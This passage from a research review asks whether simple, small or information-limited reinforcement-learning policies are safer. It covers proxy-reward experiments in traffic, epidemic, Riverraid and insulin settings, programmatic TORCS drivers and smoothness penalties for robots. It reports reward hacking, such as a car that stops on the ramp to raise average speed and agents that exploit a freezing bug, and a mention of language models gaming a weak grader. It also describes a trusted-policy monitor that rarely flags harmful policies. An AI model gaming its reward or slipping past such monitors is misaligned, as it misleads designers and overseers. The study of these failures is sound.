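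The fairest comparison with ordinary policies came from a test of missing observations. The simulator withheld each observation with a fixed probability, and the agent had to fill the gap with a prediction. None of the agents had trained with missing observations. All the methods earned about the same return when the simulator withheld nothing, so a poorly trained policy can't explain the differences that appeared as it withheld more. The compressed policies then earned more than the alternatives, which included ordinary policies paired with a separately trained predictor. However, the test measured how well the robots could run without observations, a form of robustness that has little to do with caution.

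Attacks on a four-legged robot called Ant came closer to a safety test. An adversary searched for the small change to the robot's state that would do the most damage. Robots whose policies used 3 bits or more ended up on their backs, while those with fewer bits stayed upright. A robot with an uncompressed policy was most vulnerable just before its feet left the ground, because its actions at that moment determined its path through the air. Low-bit policies also received more reward when the adversary falsified every observation.

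The compressed Ant policies were also more robust to a heavier body and a more slippery floor. Eysenbach and colleagues had to use much larger changes than earlier studies because ordinary policies already handled the smaller ones. Policies limited to 0.3 bits performed worse under normal conditions than those limited to 3.0 bits, but were more robust when conditions changed.

A smaller drop in score after a change can be a misleading sign of robustness, as Wu and Sims's grid experiments show. Their agents trained on 20 maps in turn, for 100 episodes each, and the positions of the holes or monsters differed from map to map. They measured robustness as the average score over the first 20 episodes on a new map minus the average over the last 20 on the old one. A penalty on information reduced the drop at each switch, and a large penalty sometimes turned it into a gain. Wu and Sims attribute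 the gain to underfitting, saying the agents learned so slowly that they were still improving when the map changed.

As the penalty on using information increased, the same agents relied on habit across most of the grid but still used information near holes, near the goal and on the narrow path above the cliff. A moderate penalty can therefore remove unnecessary precision while keeping the precision that prevents falls. The reward score alone does not show whether this has happened or the agent has simply learned less.

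### Simple sequences of actions

Training can also penalize an agent for the complexity of its actions. Saanum and colleagues built an agent, LZ-SAC, that used the standard file-compression program LZ4 to compress a record of its recent actions. At each step, the agent lost reward according to how many bytes its latest action added to the compressed record, so it lost less for repeating a pattern than for doing something new. Another of their agents, SPAC, replaced LZ4 with a network that learned to predict the next action.

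Agents that prefer simple action sequences may still choose routes that need precise movements. In a small navigation task, the shortest route alternated between up and right and needed fine control. MIRACLE, which is penalized for the information used in each action, went up and then right instead. The agents penalized for complex sequences took the shortest route, because alternating between two moves is a simple pattern. If that route had run along a cliff, the preference for simple sequences would have given them no reason to avoid it.

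On eight robot control tasks, Saanum and colleagues found that LZ-SAC always matched or beat soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm they built it on. SPAC earned only about 75% as much as LZ-SAC on the hopping, running and walking tasks, so LZ-SAC is the best available match for SAC in skill. With noise in the observations, LZ-SAC kept 28% of its normal return, slightly less than SAC's 30%. LZ-SAC still earned more than the others at every noise level, but mainly because it earned more without noise. SPAC and MIRACLE lost smaller shares of their returns, which were lower to begin with.

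A larger comparison found less favourable returns. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) reran robust predictable control (RPC) and LZ-SAC against SAC, with 20 training runs for each task. The paper also proposed TERL, a method that penalises only actions that a predictor cannot infer from the previous action and the surrounding states.

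| Average score | SAC | RPC | LZ-SAC | TERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 robot, walking | 85 | 26 | 5 | 137 |
| Hopper, standing | 683 | 568 | 593 | 920 |
| Walker, walking | 962 | 940 | 939 | 972 |
| Cheetah, running | 811 | 772 | 787 | 842 |
| Humanoid, walking | 317 | 53 | 1 | 479 |
| Quadruped, walking | 738 | 842 | 595 | 918 |

LZ-SAC scored below SAC on every task, and RPC did so on all but one. On the humanoid, both methods had hardly learned to walk. You et al. had an interest in the outcome because both methods competed with their own, but they took some care, testing both the original RPC program and a version built on the same code as the other agents. The original scored below SAC on all six tasks.

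They also changed the robots' weight and added noise to their actions and observations. RPC kept a larger share of its return than SAC in all 15 settings, though usually by less than three percentage points. When the robots were 50% heavier, RPC kept 78.7% of its return and SAC kept 73.2%. With moderate observation noise, RPC kept 91.9% and SAC kept 90.7%, but RPC's average score relative to the best method on each task was 0.57, compared with 0.72 for SAC. So although RPC lost proportionally less, SAC would still have been the better choice for a robot that had to work in noisy conditions.

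TERL beat SAC on all six tasks, which suggests that a preference for predictable behaviour need not reduce return. But the preference was weak. On Walker, a penalty ten times as large would have shrunk the compressed record of the robot's behaviour by only 2%, and one a hundred times as large would have halved it. The paper reports no returns for these larger penalties. The tasks also had no obstacles or bystanders, so the only conservative behaviour they could show was a regular gait.

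### Larger networks with flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues varied network size directly. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards in four simulated settings and scored them on a separate true reward that represented what the designers wanted. The largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the setting.

| Setting | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell in larger networks | Abrupt shift |
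|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises illness too little | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalises rough flying too little | No | No |
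| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses medical risk in place of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true reward. In four of those five, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour once the network passed a certain size, and its proxy reward jumped while its true reward collapsed. A designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning of this change.

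Most of the proxies looked reasonable. Even in most of the cases that went wrong, episodes with a high proxy reward tended to have a high true reward. The exception was average speed at the merge, where the two rewards were negatively correlated.

In two of the five failures, the larger network kept people further from physical harm. One was the epidemic task described earlier. In the other, the agent gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and earned reward for reducing medical risk. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues based the true reward on the patient's expected costs, with $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. The larger network's treatment cost more than it saved, though a patient who cared only about health would have preferred it.

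Riverraid had no such conflict. The larger networks that shot less and lived longer also earned more points, because they passed more checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running. These agents earned a high proxy reward because they survived and shot nothing.

Pan and colleagues also varied three other limits:

- **Precision of actions.** They rounded the car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, with the network size held constant. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. Since a coarse step leaves fewer accelerations to choose from, this comes closest to a limit on bits.
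- **Quality of observations.** More frequent testing for infection gave the epidemic agent a better view of the outbreak. Its proxy reward did not clearly change, and its true reward tended to fall slightly.
- **Length of training.** In Riverraid, the proxy that penalised rough flying too little did no harm as networks grew, but the longer training described earlier did eventually lower the true reward.

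The last result suggests that using a small network may not be enough for lasting safety, since a size that is safe after one week of training may not be safe after two.

Recent work on language models supports part of this pattern. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a size threshold for visible reward gaming in models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a partial counterexample, in which models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters learned to answer medical prompts from a weak grader's scores. All three reached similar scores from that grader, but a panel of stronger models preferred the larger models' answers. The share of newly credited points that the panel rejected grew at about the same rate in all three, so using a smaller model did not protect against gaming.

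### The car that would not merge

The motorway example shows most clearly how a flawed reward can favour keeping still. The agent observes its own position and speed and those of the cars just ahead and behind, and it chooses an acceleration. Suppose there are $n$ cars on the motorway, all travelling at speed $v$, and that one car on the ramp slows everyone to $v-d$ when it joins. If it merges, the average speed of all $n+1$ cars is $v-d$. If it stops on the ramp, the average is

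$$\frac{n v + 0}{n+1}.$$

Stopping gives the higher average whenever $d > v/(n+1)$, even though the passenger on the ramp never arrives. With 20 cars at 30 metres per second, stopping is better if merging would slow the traffic by more than about 1.4 metres per second. With 60 cars the threshold is about 0.5, so a smaller slowdown is enough to favour stopping when the motorway is busier.

The larger networks stopped the car, so less movement was associated with more harm here. A safety monitor that looked only for sudden or forceful actions would not have flagged the stationary car.

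Pan and colleagues also tested a monitor that compared each policy with a smaller one they trusted. At regular intervals, it measured how much the two policies' choices differed, and it flagged the policies that differed most. On the average-speed task, detectors based on the mean difference ranked a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one only 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector based on the range of differences reached 71%. No detector worked well on every task, so closeness to a trusted small policy did not reliably indicate safety.

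The trusted policies also varied in size. Pan and colleagues chose one with a single layer of four hidden units for the average-speed task and one with two layers of 96 units for another merging task. There is no sign of a general size below which networks are safe.

### When a smaller choice of policies makes a flawed reward safe

There is a theoretical reason why limiting an agent's options can help. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward hackable if the agent can choose between two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. With $J_1$ for the expected proxy return and $J_2$ for the expected true return, this means that some pair of available policies satisfies

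$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

One of their examples is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. The robot therefore prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the robot's battery lasts for one room at most, following the proxy no longer gives the owner a worse result, because a clean attic is worth as much as any other single clean room.

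However, restricting an agent's policies helps only if it removes the right ones. A robot that could clean either the attic alone or both of the other rooms would have only two policies, but it would still choose the wrong one.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if every policy is available, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Useful exceptions exist when the set of policies is finite, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem lacked. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line, because any reward can only rank policies along a line in one direction or the other. The corrected theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists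 for a finite set of policies, but not that the proxy an engineer has written is safe.

This theory may not explain the motorway result. The harmful policy there was stopping, which is so simple that even a network that ignores all its inputs can do it by braking constantly. The small networks could probably have represented this policy, but training did not lead them to it. If so, their good behaviour depends on the training algorithm, and a better algorithm might remove it without adding parameters.

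Later work on similar tasks has restricted agents' behaviour instead of their size. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained agents to do well under the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, measured on a reference policy's behaviour. Their objective penalises the agent for visiting situations more or less often than the reference does. It gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, provided that the agent does nothing the reference never does. If the reference always merges, for example, the bound does not cover an agent that stops permanently on the ramp. This protection depends on information about acceptable behaviour, which limiting the number of parameters does not provide.

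### What underfitting looks like in a small network

If small networks behave conservatively because they learn poorly, they should also show other signs of poor learning. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) looked for such signs in SAC, an algorithm that trains an actor (the policy) together with two critics. They cut the actor to about 32%, 5% and 1% of its usual number of weights and left the critics at full size.

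Return fell as the actor shrank. The small actors chose from a narrower range of actions, and the critics underestimated the available reward. The agents' apparent caution came from bad data. An actor that tries few actions produces little useful data for training its critics, and their low estimates then make it less likely to try more.

Two experiments support this explanation. Full-size actors trained on data collected by a small actor also did badly, and they did worse the smaller the collector was. The smallest actor generally improved when trained on a full-size actor's data, on the tasks where shrinking had hurt most. Reduced capacity alone therefore did not account for the drop in performance.

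The most effective remedy was to change how SAC combines its two critics' value estimates. SAC normally uses the lower one to guard against overestimation. When Mastikhina and colleagues used the average or the higher estimate instead, the small actors recovered much of their lost return, and on one hopping task they sometimes outperformed the full-size actor trained in the normal way. Several methods of regularizing the critics also raised the value estimates but did little to improve return.

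Averaging the critics also reduced the loss when Mastikhina and colleagues blanked out two thirds of a full-size actor's inputs. So an agent with limited information can look restrained because its training data have become too narrow, as happens with a small network. Researchers testing few-bit policies should check for this before attributing any caution to the information limit itself.

Small actors also tended to have larger weights. The size of a network's weights sets an upper bound on its sensitivity, so cutting the number of parameters can raise that bound. A network that is simpler by parameter count may therefore be more complicated when measured by the bound on its sensitivity.

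These results suggest a way to test the small traffic networks. Pan and colleagues always gave the actor and the critic the same size, so their small agents may have been limited by weak critics as well as weak actors. Training a small actor with a large critic, or on data from a large agent that stops on the ramp, would show whether the small actor still merges. If it learns to stop, its earlier good behaviour came from underfitting the proxy reward.

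### Why the two lines of work seem to agree

In both sets of experiments, agents with tighter limits did less of something undesirable. The low-bit driver overtook less, and the small traffic network didn't block the ramp. But Eysenbach and colleagues measured which situations an agent chooses when its use of information is limited, while Pan and colleagues measured how far an agent can exploit a misspecified reward.

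The difference shows when the reward changes. If the reward is accurate, a small network that fails to maximise it just performs worse, as the weaker agents did in Riverraid. A penalty on information use adds a second goal, to use as little information as possible, which remains even when the agent has learned the task perfectly. The agent therefore favours whichever behaviour needs the least information.

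Under the average-speed reward, a smaller network should therefore make a car on the motorway ramp more likely to merge, while fewer bits should make it more likely to stay on the ramp. Finding a gap to merge into takes information about the traffic, and staying stopped takes none. Suppose the penalty for that information is equivalent to 0.5 metres per second of average speed. With 20 cars at 30 metres per second, stopping then earns the higher reward if merging would slow the traffic by more than about 0.9 metres per second, compared with 1.4 without the penalty. Neither group has run this experiment.

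## Whether simple race-car programs are safer or only slower

Researchers have come closest to comparing simple and complicated drivers at similar speeds in TORCS, an open racing simulator for testing AI agents (Wymann, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2015, *TORCS*). In the first experiments, short programs completed unfamiliar tracks on which neural networks crashed. Another team then changed the reward so that networks drove more slowly, and most of the networks that learned their training track also completed the unfamiliar ones.

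### Turning a neural driver into a short program

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) wanted driving policies whose rules a person could read and a computer could check. Each policy used readings from 29 sensors to set a car's steering and acceleration. They first used reinforcement learning to train a neural network with three 600-unit layers and some smaller ones. They then used their method, neurally directed program search (NDPS), to look for a short program that imitated the network.

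A template limited the search to programs that switch between PID controllers, a standard type of feedback controller. A PID controller compares a sensor reading with a target and bases its correction on the current error, the sum of recent errors and the change in the reading since the last step.

NDPS began by recording what the network did over one lap. It then tried program structures similar to the current one, favoring shorter ones, and tuned their constants to match the network's actions as closely as possible. The new program then drove a lap, and NDPS recorded the action the network would have taken in each situation the program reached. It added these examples to its data for the next round. Without them, no program completed a lap, because the search had no examples of what to do once the car strayed from the network's path. When two programs had lap times within a second of each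 other, NDPS kept the one with fewer "if" statements.

One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. In plain words, it reads:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

error = target - engine_speed

acceleration = 3.97 * error
             + 0.01 * (sum of the last five errors)
             + 48.79 * (previous engine_speed - engine_speed)
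```

TORCS scales the car's position so that the edges of the track are at −1 and 1. On a track 10 metres wide, the car would have to be within 5 millimetres of the centre to get the higher target, so the target is probably 0.40 nearly all the time. Programs without "if" statements took only 0.04 seconds longer per lap on the easier of the two training tracks.

The program uses two of the 29 sensors, engine speed and track position, and neither detects a bend ahead. It therefore can't speed up on a straight and slow down before the next corner, so it has to hold roughly one engine speed, low enough for the sharpest bend on its training track. This probably explains much of its caution, since the program was not rewarded for driving slowly.

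The program is short, but it is sensitive to small changes in its inputs. If the engine speed falls by 0.01 between readings, the last line adds 0.49 to the acceleration.

### Unfamiliar tracks

The program took 13% longer per lap than the network on the easier training track, which later work calls G-Track-1, and 45% longer on the harder one, Aalborg. Verma and colleagues then ran each driver on two tracks it had not trained on. The program finished all four races and the network finished none. In one race, on Ruudskogen, the network crashed about 40 metres short of a full lap.

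The program's steering also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.13 on G-Track-1 against 0.60 for the network. Verma and colleagues described the program's actions as "much more conservative". But the standard deviation measures how widely the steering varies over a race, not how abruptly it changes from one moment to the next.

Another test blocked the two sensors the programs relied on. With each reading missing half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on G-Track-1 before it crashed, and the network drove 21 metres.

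Lower speed could explain much of this. The sideways grip a car needs in a bend grows with the square of its speed. On Aalborg, the program averaged 69% of the network's speed, and at that ratio it would need less than half as much grip in the same bend. A slower car also travels a shorter distance between a mistake and its correction.

### The same kind of program at different speeds

*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) introduced a second method, PROPEL, which improves a program by alternating between two steps. It trains a neural network to make small corrections to the program's actions, then searches for a new program that imitates the corrected actions. The team used PROPEL to produce both programs like the one above and regression trees, which determine an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the sensor readings.

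Each policy was trained on one of five tracks, with 25 runs per track, and tested on the other four, giving 20 pairs of training and test tracks. The programs completed the test track in at least half of the runs for 10 pairs, the trees for 5 and ordinary neural drivers for 2.

Dividing track length by median lap time also gives a rough average speed for each group of policies on its own training track. The table lists these speeds alongside the number of unfamiliar tracks, out of four, that at least half of the runs completed.

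| Training track | Program's speed | Program: tracks completed | Tree's speed | Tree: tracks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 122 km/h | 1 | 146 km/h | 1 |
| E-Road | 98 km/h | 1 | 148 km/h | 1 |
| Ruudskogen | 95 km/h | 2 | 99 km/h | 1 |
| Aalborg | 63 km/h | 3 | 85 km/h | 1 |
| Alpine-2 | 53 km/h | 3 | 58 km/h | 1 |

Programs that learned to drive slowly completed more unfamiliar tracks than those that learned to drive fast. Programs trained on the two easiest tracks usually crashed on all three harder tracks, even though they had the same simple form as the rest. The slowest programs had also practised on more difficult bends, which is another possible reason they did better.

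The trees' results suggest that speed isn't the whole explanation. Trees trained on Alpine-2 drove only slightly faster than the programs trained there, but they completed one unfamiliar track while the programs completed three. This is close to a comparison of equally competent drivers. The programs are feedback controllers, and a controller that always steers back towards the centre line may suit a new track better than a tree's thresholds, which the search fitted to readings from the old track.

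On some of the training tracks, the trees were also more reliable than networks of similar speed. On G-Track, both had a median lap of about 78 seconds, but 4% of the tree runs crashed, compared with 24% of the network runs. However, PROPEL started from a hand-written controller, an advantage the networks lacked. That controller never crashed on any of the five tracks, though it took 313 seconds to lap G-Track, about four times as long as the network.

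Verma and colleagues also started PROPEL from trained neural drivers. On the two hardest tracks, the resulting programs and trees crashed in 68% and 92% of runs, the same rates as the networks. PROPEL's reliability on those tracks therefore depended on the cautious controller it started from, not on restricting the policy to a short program or a tree.

### Slower neural drivers

In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, first presented at a workshop in 2025, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues proposed that the original networks crashed because they had learned to drive too fast. Training on a track that never requires braking doesn't teach a network to handle sharp bends. A short program can't exploit the training track as thoroughly, so it drives more slowly. They conjectured that programs that earned more reward on the training track would also fail on new tracks.

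To test this idea, they kept the training algorithm from 2018 and changed the weight on speed, $\beta$, in the reward:

$$r = \beta\, v\cos\theta - |v\sin\theta| - v\,|d|.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the direction of the track, and $d$ is the distance from the centre line, which reaches 1 at the edge. $\beta$ is 1 in the original reward and 0.5 in the cautious version.

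The cautious reward penalises speed far from the centre of the track, not speed in itself. For a car that points straight along the track, the reward simplifies to $v(\beta - |d|)$. Going faster earns more anywhere on the track when $\beta = 1$, but when $\beta = 0.5$ it earns more only in the middle half and loses reward outside it. At $d = 0.6$, for example, the reward changes from $0.4v$ to $-0.1v$. A driver that runs wide in bends therefore has a reason to take them more slowly.

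The next table combines the results, with lap times and crash distances taken from the 2018 experiments. Rajabpour and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran three copies each of the program and the original network. For the cautious networks, the table gives the share that completed each unfamiliar track, out of those that had learned to complete their training track.

| Track | Program | Network, $\beta = 1$ | Network, $\beta = 0.5$ |
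|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 62 s | 54 s | Slower than with $\beta = 1$ |
| G-Track-2 | 101 s | Crashed after 1,608 m | 0.76 |
| E-Road | 112 s | Crashed after 1,902 m | 0.69 |
| Aalborg (training) | 159 s | 110 s | Slower than with $\beta = 1$ |
| Alpine-2 | 197 s | Crashed after 1,688 m | 1.00 |
| Ruudskogen | 200 s | Crashed after 3,232 m | 1.00 |

A neural driver can therefore generalise to these tracks without being a short program. But the success rates leave out most of the networks the team trained. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete a lap of G-Track-1, and 4 of 15 did so on Aalborg. In the 2019 experiments, 15 of 25 networks with the original reward learned Aalborg. The training settings may have differed, but the cautious reward appears to make learning less reliable.

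The perfect scores for the Aalborg networks come from four drivers. If each had an even chance of completing a track, all four would complete it about one time in 16. There is even less evidence for the programs, which had three runs in the reanalysis.

A designer could discard the networks that fail in training, losing some computing time, but some of the remaining networks were still unsafe. Of the 13 that could lap G-Track-1, about a quarter crashed on G-Track-2 and nearly a third on E-Road.

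### Fewer inputs in a grid world

Rajabpour and colleagues also re-examined Karel, a grid world in which an agent climbs stairs, escapes mazes or collects markers. Earlier work had found that programs trained on small grids still worked on 100-by-100 grids, while networks mostly failed. But the programs received only the neighbouring cells as input, whereas one of the networks received the whole grid.

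A small network received the same local view as the programs, plus a record of its own last action. It needed the record because some situations look identical in that view. For example, an agent halfway up a staircase sees the same cells whether it is climbing or descending. The network scored perfectly on four of the five tasks at full size. On the fifth, harvesting, it scored 0.59 on the small grid and 0.04 on the large one.

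A local view encourages rules that work at any size, such as following the right-hand wall of a maze. It also removes details of the training grid that the network could mistake for useful signals. Simplicity therefore helped here by limiting the inputs, which a designer can do for either a program or a network. However, the Karel scores measure whether the agent completes its task, so they aren't direct evidence about caution.

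### Leaving a tight parking space

Rajabpour and colleagues compared neural drivers with small state machines, programs that switch between a few modes of driving. The third benchmark, in which a car has to leave a parking space, gave a less clear result. The policies trained with gaps of 12 to 13.5 units between the parked cars and were tested on tighter gaps of 11 to 12.

| | Training gaps | Tighter gaps |
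|---|---|---|
| Attempts solved by state machines | 26% | 16% |
| Attempts solved by networks | 86% | 18% |
| State machines that solved all 100 attempts | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Networks that solved all 100 attempts | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The programs lost only 10 percentage points when the gaps became tighter, while the networks lost 68. As in Wu and Sims's grids, a policy that starts with a lower score has less room to fall. The networks still solved slightly more of the tighter spaces. However, two of the programs handled every test case, which would be more useful than a higher average to someone who can test many policies and keep the best.

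### How much of the advantage is left

The 2026 conference version of *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* goes further than the workshop paper and concludes that networks with suitable inputs and rewards can match or exceed the programs on all three benchmarks. It also gives two conditions for a type of policy to generalise. The type has to include a policy that works in the new situations, and the training method has to be able to find it. Both programs and networks met the first condition in these tasks, but the networks needed changes to their training to meet the second.

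On this account, the short program was safer because its limits kept the search away from fast, fragile driving. The designers got a cautious driver without planning for one, which could be valuable when they don't know which hazards to penalise. But they couldn't directly control how cautious it would be. The training track largely determined the speed, and programs trained on easy tracks drove too fast for hard ones. A reward weight lets designers choose the trade-off between speed and caution.

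A computer can also prove facts about readable programs, a benefit that doesn't depend on speed. In 2018 Verma and colleagues proved that the acceleration program's output always stays between about −55 and 53 for normal sensor readings. This bound was of little use because the simulator already cuts off extreme values, but the same technique could establish more useful limits in other systems.

Some loss of speed may be unavoidable for any policy that has to work everywhere. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) studied planning tasks in which one policy has to solve every instance. In some of these tasks, no such policy can also be optimal on each instance. Similarly, a driver that must handle any track may have to leave a margin in bends where a driver that knows only that track could learn the fastest line.

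A network can also generalise by adapting as it drives. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, 2026) trained a single neural policy that adjusts to new conditions from recent experience, and reported that it drove unfamiliar vehicles reliably in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. New vehicles are a different challenge from new tracks, so this does not settle the dispute over TORCS.

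A more direct test would be easy with the 2018 program, because its speed depends on two engine-speed targets that are visible in its code. Someone could raise these targets until the program lapped Aalborg as fast as the original network, then run it on Alpine-2 and Ruudskogen. If it still finished, the feedback controllers would have an advantage beyond their low speed. The test would cover only one kind of danger, because the car drives alone in these experiments and slowing down never puts it in another driver's way.

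## Smoothness penalties in robot control

Unlike the simulated race cars, real robots wear out. A controller that flips between extreme commands heats the motors, damages the gears and drains the battery, so roboticists often train networks to change their actions gently. These networks are simple in the sense that their outputs are less sensitive to changes in their inputs, but most have as many weights as the networks they replace. Engineers have used them to control real flying and walking machines, which gives some physical evidence on whether smooth control is also safe.

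### Why learned controllers jitter

Mysore and colleagues showed the problem in a tracking task with one dimension. The agent observes its error $e_t$, the distance to a goal, and its action moves it directly. With a fixed goal,

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - a_t.$$

The ideal action equals the error, because it removes the error in one step. The agents instead learned something close to on-off control, pushing hard one way when the error was positive and hard the other way when it was negative. If every push has a size of 1, an error of 0.1 becomes −0.9, then 0.1 again, and the agent swings around the goal forever.

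Networks of the same architecture came much closer to the ideal when training penalised abrupt actions, so network size did not cause the switching. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) notes that such penalties change only the training loss. The finished network performs the same operations as an unpenalised one.

The on-off controller, like the thermostat described earlier, has a low information rate but high sensitivity. The penalty therefore made the policy simpler by one of these measures and more complicated by the other.

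The usual rewards do little to discourage switching. Mysore and colleagues suspect that agents which learn to oscillate early in training get stuck there. Simulators add to the problem because their motors can often deliver any torque at any moment (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*). An agent can then gain reward from torque changes too abrupt for a real motor, a problem also described in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025).

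Real sensors make matters worse. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LipsNet++*, trace fluctuating actions to noisy observations and oversensitive policies. The two multiply:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = J\left(\frac{ds}{dt} + \frac{d\epsilon}{dt}\right),$$

where $J$ is the policy's sensitivity, $s$ is the true state and $\epsilon$ is the sensor error. At a sensitivity of 50, a reading that flickers by 0.01 moves the action by 0.5.

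### Penalties on abrupt actions

Mysore and colleagues' method, CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness), subtracts two penalties from the training objective $J_\pi$:

$$J_{\text{CAPS}} = J_\pi - \lambda_T\,\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert - \lambda_S\,\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\rVert.$$

The temporal penalty, with weight $\lambda_T$, compares each action with the next one. The spatial penalty, with weight $\lambda_S$, compares each action with the one the network would take in $\bar s_t$, a copy of the current state with a little random noise added.

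To measure the result, they split the control signal into its frequencies and computed a smoothness score,

$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i,$$

where $M_i$ is the amplitude of frequency $f_i$, $n$ is the number of frequencies and $f_s$ is the sampling rate. Lower scores mean smoother control. An oscillation adds twice as much to the score if it is twice as fast, and also if it is twice as large. A controller can therefore improve its score by acting more slowly or by acting more weakly, and the score alone doesn't reveal which.

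On four simulated tasks with four training algorithms, CAPS lowered the score in all 16 combinations. Average return fell in nine and rose in seven, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. With the TD3 algorithm, the score on the pendulum-balancing task fell from 0.044 to 0.006, and return fell from −153 to −173. On Ant, the four-legged walker, return rose with all four algorithms.

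Mysore and colleagues found that smoothing learned during training worked on the tracking task, but filtering a finished network's output to remove jitter failed. Two filters caused some overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a total loss of control. The researchers think the network had learned how the system responds to its actions, and the filter changed that response.

### The quadrotor trials

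Mysore and colleagues then flew a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The controller had to match the rotation rates the pilot requested. They compared CAPS with a tuned PID controller and with Neuroflight, an earlier neural controller that relied on an elaborate reward to encourage smoothness.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score (thousandths) |
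|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS drew 79% less current than Neuroflight, which the paper reports as almost 80% less power. Much of that saving came from removing a fault in Neuroflight, since the PID controller already drew 65% less current than Neuroflight and tracked the pilot's commands better than any of the networks. CAPS tracked those commands less closely than Neuroflight did, though Mysore and colleagues considered an error below 10 degrees per second acceptable.

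CAPS was also more reliable. All ten agents trained with it could fly, but only a handful of the Neuroflight agents could, and the table shows the best of those. The improvement may be partly due to the simpler reward that CAPS made possible.

A policy can control a drone smoothly and use little power but still let it fall. In simulation, agents trained only to track commands used less than 20% of peak motor output. A real drone needs roughly 30% thrust to counteract gravity, which the simulator did not fully capture, so Mysore and colleagues put back a reward for keeping a minimum thrust.

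### Limits on a network's sensitivity

Other methods act on sensitivity more directly. Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, built the limit into the network. In the version that later researchers tested most, the network divides its output $f(x)$ by its own slope and multiplies the result by a learned limit $K(x)$:

$$y = K(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{\lVert \nabla f(x)\rVert + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Because $K$ depends on the input, the network can stay responsive in some situations and become sluggish in others. LipsNet++ adds a layer that learns which frequencies in the observations to suppress, and replaces the division with a training penalty on the slope. The method in *L2C2* (2022) compares actions only at points close to the path between one state and the next, so it leaves the policy free to differ elsewhere.

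For humanoid robots, Chen and colleagues penalised the average of

$$\lVert \nabla_s \log \pi(a \mid s)\rVert^2$$

over the states and actions the robot encountered. If the policy has a single action, with mean $\mu(s)$ and random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, this average works out as $\mu'(s)^2/\sigma^2$. The penalty therefore falls when the mean responds less steeply, but also when the policy acts more randomly. The method was still current in October 2026, when *DAMP* (2026) applied it to humanoid walking.

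Chen and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to walk at speeds of up to 0.8 metres per second with several penalty weights.

| Penalty weight | Action jitter | Joint speed (radians per second) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.19 | 12.92 | 28.87 |
| 0.001 | 3.69 | 11.44 | 26.32 |
| 0.002 | 3.21 | 10.65 | 26.03 |
| 0.005 | 2.10 | 10.44 | 23.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.75 | 16.11 |

A smoothness penalty weight of 0.002 removed 92% of the jitter while the joints kept 82% of their speed, so most of the motion it removed was wasted. At 0.01, the joints kept only 21% of their speed and the robot no longer followed its walking commands well. Chen and colleagues call this behaviour "overly smooth and sluggish". A comparison based on jitter alone would still have favoured the 0.01 weight.

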